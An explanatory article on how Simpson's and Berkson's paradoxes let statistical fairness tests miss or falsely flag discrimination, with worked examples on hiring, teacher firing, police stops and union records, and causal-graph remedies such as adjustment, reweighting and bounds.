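# How Simpson's and Berkson's paradoxes can hide discrimination from statistical fairness tests

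## Fairness tests that compare recorded rates

A fairness test is a calculation that checks whether a decision process, such as hiring, lending or university admission, treats groups of people alike. The most widely used tests compare rates between groups, and the process passes if the rates are equal. An auditor splits the records of past decisions by a protected attribute (the characteristic on which someone alleges discrimination), such as sex or race, and calculates how often each group received the favourable decision, or how often that decision turned out to be right.

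Comparisons of recorded rates can mislead in two well-known ways. In Simpson's paradox, an association in a whole population vanishes or reverses within each of its parts. In Berkson's paradox, an association appears or changes because the records include only cases that passed some filter. Either paradox can make a discriminatory process pass a fairness test or a fair process fail one. Many of these tests have names from machine learning because software now makes or prepares many of the decisions, but the arithmetic is the same when a committee decides.

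### Five tests on twelve applicants

Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, apply the common fairness tests to an invented employer with twelve applicants, five women and seven men. The data include each applicant's sex, education and experience, whether they were hired, and whether they are labelled suitable for the job. Three of the women are suitable, and the employer hires one of them and one of the two unsuitable women. Five of the men are suitable, and the employer hires three of them and one of the two unsuitable men.

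Let A be the protected attribute (0 for women, 1 for men), Ŷ the decision (1 for hired) and Y the label (1 for suitable). The bar in P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) means "given that", so the expression is the share of women whom the employer hires.

*Statistical parity*, or demographic parity, requires equal rates of the favourable decision in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The employer hires two of five women (40%) and four of seven men (57%), and so fails.

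*Conditional statistical parity* requires equal rates among people who share some stated characteristic E, such as their education or the department they applied to:

P(Ŷ = 1 | E = e, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | E = e, A = 1) for every value e

Four applicants have an education level of 8 and an experience level of 2. The employer hires both men but only one of the two women, and unequal hiring rates in one such group are enough to fail the test.

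*Equal opportunity*, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced, looks only at people who merit the favourable decision:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1)

Here the employer hires one in three suitable women and three in five suitable men.

*Equalized odds*, from the same paper, adds the matching requirement for people who do not merit it:

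P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1) for y = 0 and y = 1

The employer meets the added requirement because it hires half of the unsuitable applicants of each sex, but it still fails the test as a whole because it hires suitable men and suitable women at different rates.

*Predictive parity* swaps the two variables and starts from the people who got the job:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 1)

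Half of the women whom the employer hired are suitable, against three quarters of the men.

None of these conditions is a complete account of fairness, even when neither paradox is present. An employer can satisfy statistical parity while choosing carefully among men and carelessly among women, as long as it hires the same percentage of each. Hardt and colleagues point out that a lender who predicted every default would violate statistical parity wherever default rates differ between groups. Makhlouf and colleagues construct a case in which an employer hires 94 unsuitable men and still satisfies equal opportunity, because that condition ignores everyone with Y = 0.

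Equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity are also unreliable when the label they compare decisions against is biased. A lender can observe whether a borrower repaid, but a label for whether an applicant deserved a job usually comes from an earlier human judgment, which may have been biased. Statistical parity avoids this problem because it needs no label, but it ignores merit altogether.

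### Why these tests are observational

An auditor can compute all five tests from the recorded columns alone, because they depend only on how often each combination of recorded values occurs (the joint distribution). If the decision, outcome and protected attribute are each yes/no variables, there are eight combinations, and their frequencies determine the result of every test above except conditional statistical parity, which also needs a column for E. Hardt and colleagues call a test "oblivious" when it uses only those three variables. The broader term *observational* also covers tests that use E, and means that the test makes no assumption about what causes what.

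Relying only on recorded frequencies is an advantage because firms often keep their scoring formulas secret, and an outsider may have only scores, outcomes and group membership. Hardt and colleagues also wanted to avoid subjective readings of individual features, which any test that used more than these frequencies would require. The drawback is that two employers with identical frequencies get identical results, even if they reached their decisions in very different ways.

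More data reduces the errors caused by small samples, but not the errors that arise from Simpson's and Berkson's paradoxes. Those remain even if the auditor knows the joint distribution exactly, which Hardt and colleagues assume to set sampling error aside.

### Causal graphs, and seeing versus setting

Describing what an observational test leaves out requires a way to write down causes, usually a causal graph. Each variable in the graph is a point, and each arrow stands for a direct influence of one variable on another. The arrows are assumptions based on knowledge of how the process works, and the data can at best contradict some of them. Three small graphs recur throughout the subject.

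A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) gives the example of a system that decides which teachers to fire and allegedly penalizes those who were given weak classes. The school's neighbourhood affects both the level of the class and the chance of being fired (class level ← neighbourhood → firing). Class level and firing can therefore be correlated even if class level has no influence on the decision.

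A *mediator* is a variable through which one variable affects another. Suppose sex affects how many years of experience people accumulate, and experience affects hiring (sex → experience → hiring). If there is also an arrow straight from sex to hiring, it represents the direct effect, which is the part of sex's influence on hiring that does not pass through the mediator, experience.

A *collider* is a variable that two other variables both affect. Suppose an employer interviews everyone who has a high test score or a personal recommendation, and that scores and recommendations are unrelated among applicants. Being interviewed is then a collider (score → interview ← recommendation). Among the people interviewed, anyone without a recommendation must have a high score, so the two are negatively associated even though neither affects the other.

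Comparing people with the same value of a confounder removes a misleading association. Comparing people with the same value of a mediator removes part of the influence being studied, and comparing people with the same value of a collider can create an association where none existed. Conditional statistical parity holds E fixed, so what it measures depends on E's position in the causal graph, which can't be determined from the frequencies alone.

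With the same graphs, we can distinguish observing a value from setting it. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the rate of the decision among people who have the value a. P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = a)) is the rate that would result if an outside intervention gave everyone the value a. The symbol *do* marks this intervention, and we represent it on the graph by deleting every arrow that points into A and keeping the rest.

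With a single confounder C, the two quantities differ only in their weights:

Seeing: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = Σ P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, C = c) × P(C = c | A = a)

Setting: P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = a)) = Σ P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, C = c) × P(C = c)

Both sums run over the values c. In the teacher example, Ŷ = 1 means being fired. Teachers with weak classes work mostly in poor neighbourhoods, so the firing rate *seen* among them mostly reflects firing in poor neighbourhoods. *Setting* the class level instead weights each kind of neighbourhood by its share of all teachers, whatever classes they have. The second formula is correct only if C accounts for every non-causal route between A and the decision and is not an effect of A.

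When nothing confounds an attribute with a decision, observing the attribute and setting it by intervention give the same decision rates. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2022), in *Identifiability of Causal-based Fairness Notions*, note that this holds regardless of any mediators. This matters a good deal for an attribute such as sex, which few of the variables in an employer's or a university's files could have caused. If nothing confounds sex with the decision, and no filter has shaped the records, the difference in recorded rates equals the total effect of sex on the decision, through all routes together. Whether that effect amounts to discrimination depends on how discrimination is defined.

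### Three things called discrimination

The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) defines racial discrimination in two parts. The first is treating someone worse than a similarly situated person of another race because of race. The second is applying a rule that does not mention race but affects racial groups unequally and rests on a factor without adequate justification. An example is an employer who rejects everyone with an arrest record, where this excludes more applicants from disadvantaged groups and does little for the business. American law has narrower counterparts to both parts, called disparate treatment and disparate impact.

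A third thing people call discrimination is disadvantage that arose before the decision. The National Research Council describes how it accumulates across generations, through successive stages of schooling or a career, and from one area of life to another, as when segregated housing leads to worse schools and then to worse jobs. Small biases at each stage can add up to a large gap, and a measurement at one time and place captures little of it. A fairness test can miss it entirely, as in an example from Makhlouf and colleagues where 16 of 20 male applicants are qualified but only 2 of 20 female applicants are. An employer who fills nine posts with eight of the qualified men and one of the qualified women satisfies equalized odds exactly, because half of the qualified applicants in each group are hired and none of the unqualified ones are. If earlier exclusion explains why so few of the women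 are qualified, the test does not detect it.

The choice of meaning matters in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. A power company required a high-school diploma for transfers to other jobs within the firm. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) treats it as a case with no direct discrimination, because Black and white employees with the same schooling had the same chance to transfer. But the diploma was unrelated to whether someone could do the work, and Black employees who could do the work were more likely than their white counterparts to lack a diploma, partly because of discrimination in secondary education. The Court sided with the employees.

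Bohren and colleagues, who are economists, conclude from this that any study of discrimination must define "equally qualified." Duke Power's rule looks nondiscriminatory if the term means that two employees have matching diplomas, but not if it means that they could do the job equally well.

### Misses and false alarms

A fairness test can make two kinds of error. It can find no discrimination in a process that discriminates (a *miss*), or find discrimination in a process that does not discriminate in the sense at issue (a *false alarm*). Makhlouf and colleagues warn in their survey of causal notions of fairness that using the wrong notion can lead to either error.

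Whether a test result is a miss or a false alarm depends on which sense of discrimination is meant. In Bohren and colleagues' description of Duke Power, conditional statistical parity finds no discrimination when E is the diploma. That result is correct if discrimination means different treatment because of race, but it misses the unequal effect of a neutral rule. A gap in the plain transfer rates would correctly indicate unequal effect but would be a false alarm about different treatment. Much of the disagreement over particular fairness tests arises because people use different senses of discrimination and so attribute opposite errors to the same number.

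Makhlouf and colleagues make the strongest general claim about these errors in their 2022 paper on identifiability. They state that observational notions of fairness, including statistical parity, equalized odds and predictive parity, fail to identify bias under Simpson's or Berkson's paradox. Causal notions, which compare what would happen under different settings of the protected attribute, are in their view "immune to such anomalies and hence more reliable to assess fairness". They acknowledge that the recorded data are not always sufficient to compute a causal quantity, but they treat this as a measurement problem that does not affect the immunity.

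Both halves of the claim need qualification. The first is about missed discrimination, but the paper's example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, where a gap between men and women almost disappeared within departments. If the charge is that departments treated women differently, this example is a false alarm, so showing a miss requires a different one.

The second half of the 2022 thesis runs into difficulty in the same case. *Counterfactual fairness*, a causal notion that Kusner and colleagues proposed, requires that a person would have received the same decision had their protected attribute been different. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that this condition implies statistical parity in the Berkeley example. Any process that violates statistical parity there also violates counterfactual fairness, so an auditor who switched from the observational test to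 this causal one would get the same false alarm. At least one causal notion is therefore not immune to Simpson's paradox, and the second half of the thesis needs testing as much as the first.

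## How combining groups can hide unequal treatment

A test of statistical parity misses discrimination when two groups have equal overall rates but unequal rates inside the parts that make up the whole. The statistician Edward Simpson published figures with this pattern in 1951. His example concerns 52 patients, some of whom received a treatment, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) sets out the numbers:

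| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 8 of 13 recovered (62%) | 4 of 7 recovered (57%) |
| Women | 12 of 27 recovered (44%) | 2 of 5 recovered (40%) |
| All | 20 of 40 recovered (50%) | 6 of 12 recovered (50%) |

Treated patients recovered more often than untreated patients among both men and women, yet the overall recovery rates of the two groups were exactly the same. This happened because men recovered more often than women with or without the treatment, and they made up most of the untreated group but only a third of the treated group. The same arithmetic applies to decisions about people. If the treated and untreated patients were instead two ethnic groups, and recovery were loan approval, the lender would favour one ethnic group among both men and women and still satisfy statistical parity.

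Others noticed such effects before Simpson. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, traces them to papers by Karl Pearson and colleagues in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903. In the version now named after Yule, an association appears in the combined figures but not in any of the parts. Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel described a complete reversal in a 1934 logic textbook, in which every part shows the opposite association to the combined figures. Colin Blyth described reversals again in 1972 and gave the paradox its name.

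### Rates and composition

All of these cases follow from the fact that a group's overall rate is a weighted average of its rates in each part. Let z stand for a part, such as a sex, a department or a neighbourhood. Write r1(z) for the rate of the decision among members of group 1 in part z, and w1(z) for the share of group 1 that belongs to part z. Define r0(z) and w0(z) in the same way for group 0. The overall rates are:

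R1 = Σ w1(z) × r1(z)

R0 = Σ w0(z) × r0(z)

To split the gap between them, add and subtract Σ w1(z) × r0(z), which is the rate that group 0 would have if its members were spread across the parts in the way that group 1's are. Collecting terms gives:

R1 − R0 = Σ w1(z) × [r1(z) − r0(z)] + Σ r0(z) × [w1(z) − w0(z)]

The sum on the left is the *rate term*, an average of the gaps within the parts. The sum on the right is the *composition term*, the gap that would remain if group 1 had the same rates as group 0 in every part and differed only in how its members were spread across the parts.

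Statistical parity requires only that the total be zero, so a process satisfies it whenever the two terms cancel. In Simpson's table, the rate term is +4.4 percentage points for the treated patients and the composition term is −4.4 points. Testing for parity gives a false alarm about unequal treatment when the rate term is close to zero but the composition term is not, which is roughly what happened at Berkeley.

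The composition term vanishes if both groups are spread across the parts in the same proportions, or if group 0 has the same rate in every part. Cancellation can therefore happen only if a third variable is associated with both the group and the decision. An auditor can also rule out a reversal if group 1's lowest rate in any part is higher than group 0's highest, because group 1 must then have the higher overall rate, however its members are spread. If group 1 does better in every part but the two ranges of rates overlap, some group sizes will produce a reversal.

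In simulations by Marios Pavlides and Michael Perlman, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reversals occurred in at most 3% of tables filled at random. This gives auditors little reassurance, because people do not sort themselves into departments, districts and occupations at random, and most records have many columns that could be used to group them.

### The teacher-firing example

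In the teacher-firing example that Makhlouf and colleagues invented for their survey of causal notions, the two terms cancel exactly. Half of the teachers work in low-income neighbourhoods and half in high-income ones. Four in five classes in low-income neighbourhoods are weak at the start of the year, and four in five classes in high-income neighbourhoods are strong. The charge is that the system penalizes teachers for having weak classes, so class level takes the place of the protected attribute. For 1,000 teachers, the probabilities in the survey give these results:

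| Neighbourhood | Teachers with weak classes | Teachers with strong classes |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income | 4 of 400 fired (1%) | 2 of 100 fired (2%) |
| High-income | 25 of 100 fired (25%) | 27 of 400 fired (6.75%) |
| All | 29 of 500 fired (5.8%) | 29 of 500 fired (5.8%) |

The system fires 5.8% of each group and so satisfies statistical parity. With the teachers who have weak classes as group 1, the split is:

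Rate term: 0.8 × (1 − 2) + 0.2 × (25 − 6.75) = −0.8 + 3.65 = +2.85 points

Composition term: 2 × (0.8 − 0.2) + 6.75 × (0.2 − 0.8) = 1.2 − 4.05 = −2.85 points

On average, a teacher with a weak class is more likely to be fired than a teacher with a strong class in the same kind of neighbourhood. The overall rates hide this because most teachers with weak classes work in low-income neighbourhoods, where the system fires very few teachers.

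Setting the class level, as opposed to observing it, removes the concealment. If every teacher had a weak class, the system would fire 1% of the half in low-income neighbourhoods and 25% of the other half, or 13% overall. If every teacher had a strong class, it would fire 2% of one half and 6.75% of the other, or 4.4% overall. (The survey's formula for the *observed* rates weights each neighbourhood by the share of its classes at a given level. The correct weight is the share of teachers at that level who work in the neighbourhood, and the two agree here only because both variables divide the teachers in half.)

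The 8.6-point gap between 13% and 4.4% is about three times the rate term of 2.85 points because the two figures use different weights. The rate term is weighted by where teachers with weak classes now work, so it measures the effect of class level on those teachers. If teachers with strong classes are group 1 instead, the size of the rate term is 14.4 points, which is how much their firing rate would rise if they had weak classes. The 8.6-point figure covers all teachers and is halfway between 2.85 and 14.4 because the two groups are the same size. An auditor who reports a rate term therefore has to state which group's composition supplied the weights.

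### Cancellation without a reversal

Statistical parity fails to detect this kind of bias, but conditional statistical parity can detect it with neighbourhood as the stated characteristic. In the example from Makhlouf and colleagues, the conditional test compares 1% with 2% and 25% with 6.75%, and the system fails both comparisons. The test is observational, and the one extra column it needs, neighbourhood, is an input to the firing system. Makhlouf and colleagues' conclusion that any fairness notion that relies solely on correlation will fail to detect this kind of bias is therefore too strong.

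The example is not a strict case of Simpson's paradox either. In low-income neighbourhoods the system fires teachers with weak classes less often than their colleagues, but in high-income neighbourhoods it fires them more often. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the name only when the association changes in every subpopulation, and treats an effect that differs between subpopulations as an interaction.

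When there is an interaction, the weights can determine the direction of an audit's result, unless the difference has the same direction in every subgroup. If 98% of the teachers with weak classes worked in low-income neighbourhoods and the firing rates stayed the same, the rate term would be about −0.6 points, and the system would appear to favour these teachers. With slightly different weights, the rate term would be zero even though the system treated the two groups unequally in both kinds of neighbourhood.

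Makhlouf and colleagues modelled their example on one that does have this property. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) imagine an employer in a state that bans discrimination based on past convictions. Half of the applicants are men and half are women, and 99% of the men but only 1% of the women have a conviction. The employer hires 6% of the men with a conviction and 20% of the men without one. For women, the rates are 1% and 5%. A conviction therefore reduces an applicant's chance of being hired by more than two thirds for either sex.

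Overall, though, the employer hires 5.95% of applicants with a conviction and 5.15% of those without, because it prefers men and nearly everyone with a conviction is a man. For people with convictions, the rate term is −13.9 points and the composition term is +14.7 points. The employer would hire 3.5% of applicants if all of them had a conviction and 12.5% if none did.

Comparing applicants of the same sex would also expose this employer, but Nabi and Shpitser argue that this approach does not work in general. Some of the relevant variables may be impossible to measure, and a causal quantity can be a more complicated function of the data than a set of rates within subgroups. This objection is sounder than the blanket one about correlation. Under it, the right extra variable can still reveal discrimination, but an auditor must have data on that variable and know that it is the right one.

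The cancellation in these examples can happen unintentionally, but someone could also arrange it deliberately. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) notes that statistical parity for a protected group does not imply parity for subsets of the group. In its example, an advertiser can show an advertisement to equal shares of the group and of outsiders, while choosing group members who are likely to want the product and outsiders who are very unlikely to want it.

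### When to compare within parts

An auditor should not always make comparisons within parts, even though they expose both the firing system and the employer. An example from Pearl shows why. Of forty patients who take a drug, 50% recover, compared with 40% of the forty who do not take it. Among men, the recovery rate is 60% with the drug and 70% without. Among women, it is 20% with the drug and 30% without. Sex is a confounder because men are more likely to take the drug and more likely to recover anyway. The separate tables are therefore the right ones, and the drug does harm. The overall recovery rate would be 40% if everyone took it and 50% if no one did.

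The same numbers could also come from grouping patients by their blood pressure after treatment instead of by sex. If the drug works partly by changing blood pressure, then blood pressure is a mediator, and comparing patients with the same blood pressure removes part of the drug's effect. As long as nothing confounds the drug's effect on recovery, the combined table is the right one in this case, and the drug raises the recovery rate from 40% to 50%. The two causal structures can produce identical frequencies, so we can't determine which is true by any calculation on the table.

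Simpson had already noticed that whether the combined table or the separate ones give the sensible answer depends on the story behind the data. According to Pearl, nobody remarked on this until Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick repeated the observation in 1981 with a more realistic example. They explained the difference without causal language, which most statisticians then avoided.

The same ambiguity affects fairness tests. *Causality, Fairness, and Statistical Parity*, an online tutorial, adapts the convictions example to a hiring algorithm that uses education as well as criminal record. The algorithm hires 29% of applicants with a conviction and 29% of those without. If education affects who acquires a conviction, education is a confounder, and setting the conviction status gives hiring rates of 12% with a conviction and 26% without. If a conviction instead affects how much education people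 complete, education is a mediator, and the rates after setting are the same 29% as before. Reversing one arrow turns a finding of strong discrimination into a finding of no overall effect, although the records have not changed. (Even in that case, a direct effect could be present and an indirect effect could cancel it.)

The *adjustment formula* corrects for confounding. It is the earlier formula for setting a value, with a set of recorded variables Z in place of the single confounder C, and it weights each value of Z by its share of the whole population. Because these weights are the same for both groups, the composition term disappears and only the differences in rates remain. Pearl shows that an action that raises the chance of an outcome in every part of a population must also raise it in the whole, provided that the action does not change the relative sizes of the parts. Reversals seem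 impossible at first, Pearl argues, because people apply this rule about actions to figures that only describe observations.

Z must meet the same conditions as C, which together form the *back-door criterion*. Z must contain no effect of A, and it must block every path between A and the decision that has an arrow pointing into A. Holding a common cause fixed blocks a path that runs through it, but a path through a collider is already blocked unless the collider is held fixed. In the firing example, the only path to block runs through the neighbourhood, so adjusting for the neighbourhood is enough.

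A correct graph is not enough if the data are too sparse. Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022), in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, list further assumptions, including that each group must appear at every value of Z. If all the women who apply have doctorates and all the men have only master's degrees, the records cannot separate the effect of sex from that of education. The convictions example comes close to this problem, because a pool of 1,000 women would contain only ten with a conviction, but the adjustment formula gives their hiring rate half of the weight in the 3.5% figure.

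Rahmattalabi and Xiang also require that the recorded categories have no hidden versions that the employer treats differently. This assumption could fail if the records list only two genders and some applicants are non-binary. The decision about one candidate must not depend on who else has applied, but it would if a recruiter who had just put forward three women judged the fourth differently for that reason. Finally, Z must include every confounder, and observational data can never confirm that it does.

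Adjusting for a variable that the protected attribute affects can hide discrimination. Rahmattalabi and Xiang describe a company whose interviewers give candidates of one gender unfairly low scores. If the company then hires strictly by score, a comparison of candidates with equal scores finds no relationship between gender and hiring, because the discrimination happened in the scoring.

This danger is more common in practice than the two confounding examples suggest. Class level and criminal record both have causes that an auditor can name, but sex is rarely confounded, so a third variable such as department or level of education is usually a mediator. The tutorial treats race the same way, which is a less safe assumption because race runs in families along with wealth and place of residence. An auditor who wants to measure only the direct effect can still be right to compare within departments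 or education levels, but the reason is then a choice about what counts as discrimination, not a need to remove confounding.

Splitting the records by every available column does not help either. Pearl gives a hypothetical study in which students who smoke get higher grades than non-smokers overall, lower grades than non-smokers of the same age, and higher grades than non-smokers of the same age and parental income. Each added column can reverse the result, and an analyst cannot tell from the frequencies when to stop.

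A fairness test can still mislead if it groups people only by things that happened before the decision, or that the protected attribute could not have affected. Suppose a head teacher's favour gets a teacher both a strong class and a seat on a school committee, while skill also earns a seat and protects the teacher from being fired. Class level has no effect on committee membership, and the seat may come before the class. But committee membership is a collider on the path class level ← favour → committee ← skill → firing, so looking only at committee members links class level to firing. Among them, teachers with weak classes are less likely to have had the head's favour and more likely to have earned their seats through skill, so the system will fire them less often even if it ignores class level.

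## How selection into the data can hide unequal treatment

In the committee example, the auditor chose to look only at committee members. Often, the records themselves include only people who have already passed a filter, such as borrowers whom a bank approved or civilians whom the police stopped. If the filter depends on both the protected attribute and something else that affects the decision, the groups can have equal rates in the records even when their rates in the full population are unequal.

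### Berkson's hospital patients

Berkson (1946), in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, warned against using tables of hospital patients to judge whether two conditions are related in the general population. His example concerned diabetes and cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder. Suppose that in a town of 10,000 people each condition affects 10% and the two are unrelated. Each condition alone puts 20% of those who have it in hospital, the two together put 36% there, and 1% of everyone else is in hospital for other reasons. (These numbers are invented.)

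| | People in the town | Hospital patients |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions | 100 | 36 |
| Diabetes only | 900 | 180 |
| Cholecystitis only | 900 | 180 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 81 |

In the town, 10% of people have cholecystitis, whether or not they have diabetes. In the hospital, 36 of the 216 diabetics have it (17%), compared with 180 of the 261 other patients (69%). A researcher with only the hospital's records might conclude that diabetes protects against cholecystitis.

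Diabetes and cholecystitis can each lead to hospital admission, so admission is a collider in the causal graph (diabetes → admission ← cholecystitis). Studying only hospital patients holds admission fixed. A patient without diabetes must be in hospital for some other reason, which is often cholecystitis.

How much a filter distorts an association depends on four selection rates. The *odds ratio* is the odds of cholecystitis among diabetics divided by the odds among everyone else, and it equals 1 when the two are unrelated. Write s11 for the share of people with both conditions who enter the records, s10 and s01 for the shares with only one, and s00 for the share with neither. Then:

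Odds ratio in the records = odds ratio in the population × (s11 × s00) / (s10 × s01)

For the hospital, the last factor is (0.36 × 0.01) / (0.20 × 0.20) = 0.09. It would be 1 if admission depended on only one of the conditions, or if each condition multiplied the chance of admission by the same amount whether or not the other was present. Selecting on a collider therefore doesn't always distort the odds ratio. The factor can also hide a real association. If diabetes raised the odds of cholecystitis elevenfold and the admission rates stayed the same, the two conditions would appear almost unrelated in the hospital's files.

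In *Observations by a statistical watchdog*, a statistician recalls a medical paper that reported a negative correlation between arteriosclerosis and cancer in autopsy data. He and a physician, Willem van der Linden, used a small numerical example to show that different death risks could produce this correlation even if the diseases were unrelated among the living. Selection was therefore a possible explanation, but the example didn't establish that it was the right one. In *An empirical demonstration of Berkson's bias*, Roberts, Spitzer and colleagues noted that the bias had lacked empirical support and looked for it in household surveys of health service use.

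### An invented example: police encounters

The same mechanism can make a discriminatory process satisfy statistical parity. Suppose that police meet 1,000 Black and 1,000 white civilians, and that 200 of the encounters in each group are serious. Officers stop everyone in a serious encounter. They also stop 200 Black civilians in minor encounters, but no white civilians. They never use force without a stop. All the numbers are invented:

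| | Black civilians | White civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Force in serious stops | 120 of 200 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Force in minor stops | 40 of 200 (20%) | no stops |
| Force in all stops | 160 of 400 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Force in all encounters | 160 of 1,000 (16%) | 80 of 1,000 (8%) |

An auditor with only the stop records finds that officers used force on 40% of the people stopped in each group. The police pass the test, even though they used force on Black civilians twice as often per encounter.

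Being stopped is a collider on the path race → stop ← seriousness → force. Race and seriousness are unrelated among all encounters, since a fifth are serious in each group. Among stops they are strongly related, because all of the stopped white civilians but only half of the stopped Black civilians were in serious encounters. Minor stops rarely lead to force, so they lower the overall rate of force against stopped Black civilians and offset their harsher treatment in serious stops.

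The missing 8 percentage points come from two kinds of unequal treatment. Of the 80 additional uses of force on Black civilians, 40 happened because officers used force on them more readily in serious stops (120 times, compared with 80 for white civilians). The other 40 happened in minor stops, which white civilians did not experience.

If the records include seriousness, a test of conditional statistical parity can detect the gap between 60% and 40%, but not the effect of the additional stops. Suppose officers used force in 40% of serious stops for both groups and nothing else changed. The test would then show no difference in serious stops, and it couldn't compare minor stops because none involved white civilians. Comparing all stops would even make police seem harsher toward white civilians, with force in 40% of their stops against 30% for Black civilians. Yet police would still use force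 in 12% of encounters with Black civilians and 8% of encounters with white civilians.

### When the analyst creates the filter

The auditor in that example had no data on encounters that ended without a stop, but an analyst who has all 2,000 encounters can make the same mistake by controlling for whether a stop took place. The rate of force is 40% in both groups among people whom officers stopped, and zero in both among those they did not. The police therefore satisfy conditional statistical parity with the stop as the stated characteristic, although comparing the rates of force across all encounters, 16% and 8%, would have exposed the difference.

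An analyst who has controlled for a collider can drop that variable and return to the full data, but an auditor whose file omits the unselected people doesn't have the full data and needs a different remedy.

In the graph, the stop is a mediator as well as a collider, because race affects who gets stopped and officers can use force only after a stop. Comparing only stopped people removes the part of race's effect that passes through the decision to stop and distorts the part that remains. An auditor who wants only the direct effect of race on force after a stop still has to account for seriousness.

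### A formula for selection bias

*Dissecting Causal Biases* (Binkytė, Zhioua and Turki, 2023) derives an expression for the size of the error. In its example, an employer is suspected of choosing candidates by political belief, and most of the data come from labour union records. Liberals join unions more often than conservatives, and getting a job also makes people more likely to join. Union membership is therefore a collider (belief → union ← hiring), and this time the hiring decision itself affects who enters the records.

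Let W be 1 for union members and 0 for everyone else. Binkytė and colleagues define selection bias as the gap between the groups with W held fixed, minus the plain gap in the whole population:

SelBias = Σ [P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, W = w) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, W = w)] × P(W = w) − [P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)]

The sum runs over both values of W. If the two groups are the same size, their result is equivalent to:

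SelBias = [P(W = 1 | A = 0) − P(W = 1)] × [(β − α) + (δ − γ)]

Here α and β are the rates at which people in group 0 receive the decision when W = 0 and W = 1, and γ and δ are the same rates for group 1. The first bracket is zero if both groups pass the filter equally often. The second adds up how much more often people who passed the filter receive the decision than people who did not. If either bracket is zero, there is no bias by this definition.

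The algebra also works for the police example, with white civilians as group 0 and W = 1 for a stop. Officers stopped 20% of white civilians and 30% of all civilians, so the first bracket is −0.1. The second bracket is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. The bias is their product, −0.08, or −8 percentage points, which cancels the true gap of +8.

*Confounding bias* has the same formula with the opposite sign. Binkytė and colleagues define it as the plain gap minus the causal effect. In both cases, an analyst computes the plain gap and the gap with W held fixed, then discards the first if W is a confounder or the second if W is a collider.

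The formula averages over both values of W, which limits its use in audits, because a file of union records contains only people with W = 1. Suppose that 1,000 liberals and 1,000 conservatives apply and the employer hires half of each group. Among liberals, 60% of those hired and 30% of those rejected are union members. Among conservatives, the figures are 40% and 10%. The union's records then contain 450 liberals, of whom the employer hired 300 (67%), and 250 conservatives, of whom it hired 200 (80%). The auditor sees a false gap of 13 points against liberals. The formula gives only 7 points, because it also counts the much smaller gap among non-members, who are not in the file. It therefore applies to an analyst who has everyone's records and controls for membership. For a file of members only, the bias is δ − β minus the plain gap.

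Binkytė and colleagues also treat the case where all the relationships are linear. Let a be the strength of the effect of the protected attribute on the decision, h its direct effect on W, and e the effect of the decision on W. With every variable scaled to have a variance of 1, their expression can be factored into:

SelBias = −e × (1 − a²) × (h + ae) / [1 − (h + ae)²]

If a = 0.25 and h and e are both 0.4, the bias is −0.25, so controlling for W makes a real effect disappear completely. The sign of the bias depends on the signs of the arrows. In the union example from *Causality for ML Fairness* (Zhioua, 2023), the bias is positive when the two arrows into membership have opposite signs and negative when both are positive.

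### Repairing the bias

The most direct fix is to get information about the people the filter removed, and a simple count can be enough. In the police example, officers used no force on anyone they did not stop, so the auditor needs only the number of encounters with each group to recover the rates of 16% and 8%. Even an estimate of the ratio between those two numbers helps. The stop records contain twice as many uses of force against Black civilians as against white civilians, so the rate per encounter is higher for Black civilians unless police encountered at least twice as many of them.

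Partial information about rejected applicants can be enough for one fairness test but not another. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes a bank that knows whether a borrower repaid only if it approved the loan, a problem researchers call *selective labels*. The bank still has the applications it rejected, so an auditor can check statistical parity among all applicants. The auditor cannot check equal opportunity without further assumptions, because that test requires knowing which of the rejected applicants would have repaid.

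A second repair is to weight each record by one divided by its probability of entering the data. In the union example, the 300 hired liberals each had a 60% chance of being in the records, so they stand for 300 / 0.6 = 500 people. The 150 rejected liberals each had a 30% chance, so they also stand for 500. The same calculation gives 500 hired and 500 rejected conservatives. Both groups then have a 50% hiring rate, which removes the false alarm.

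The selection probabilities are hard to find. They depend on belief and hiring together, and they cannot be estimated from the union's records alone because those include only members. Weighting also requires that every kind of person had some chance of selection. It fails in the police example because officers never stopped white civilians in minor encounters, so there are no records of those encounters to weight. Counting each minor stop of a Black civilian four times would also change the question to how often police would use force if they stopped everyone.

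When neither repair is possible, an auditor can calculate *bounds*, the lowest and highest values consistent with the records. Suppose that 5% of each group is missing and that 40% of the rest of each group received the favourable decision. A group's true rate would be 38% if all its missing people received the unfavourable decision, and 43% if they all received the favourable one. The true gap between the groups could therefore be anywhere from −5 to +5 percentage points. If most of the population is missing, as in the police example, such bounds are nearly useless without further information.

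Fawkes and colleagues automate this kind of calculation. The auditor draws a causal graph of how people enter the data, sets a maximum for the share who are missing, and adds anything else known about them. A solver then searches for the smallest and largest values of the fairness measure that are consistent with these assumptions. The auditor can repeat this with larger missing shares to find when the result stops being informative.

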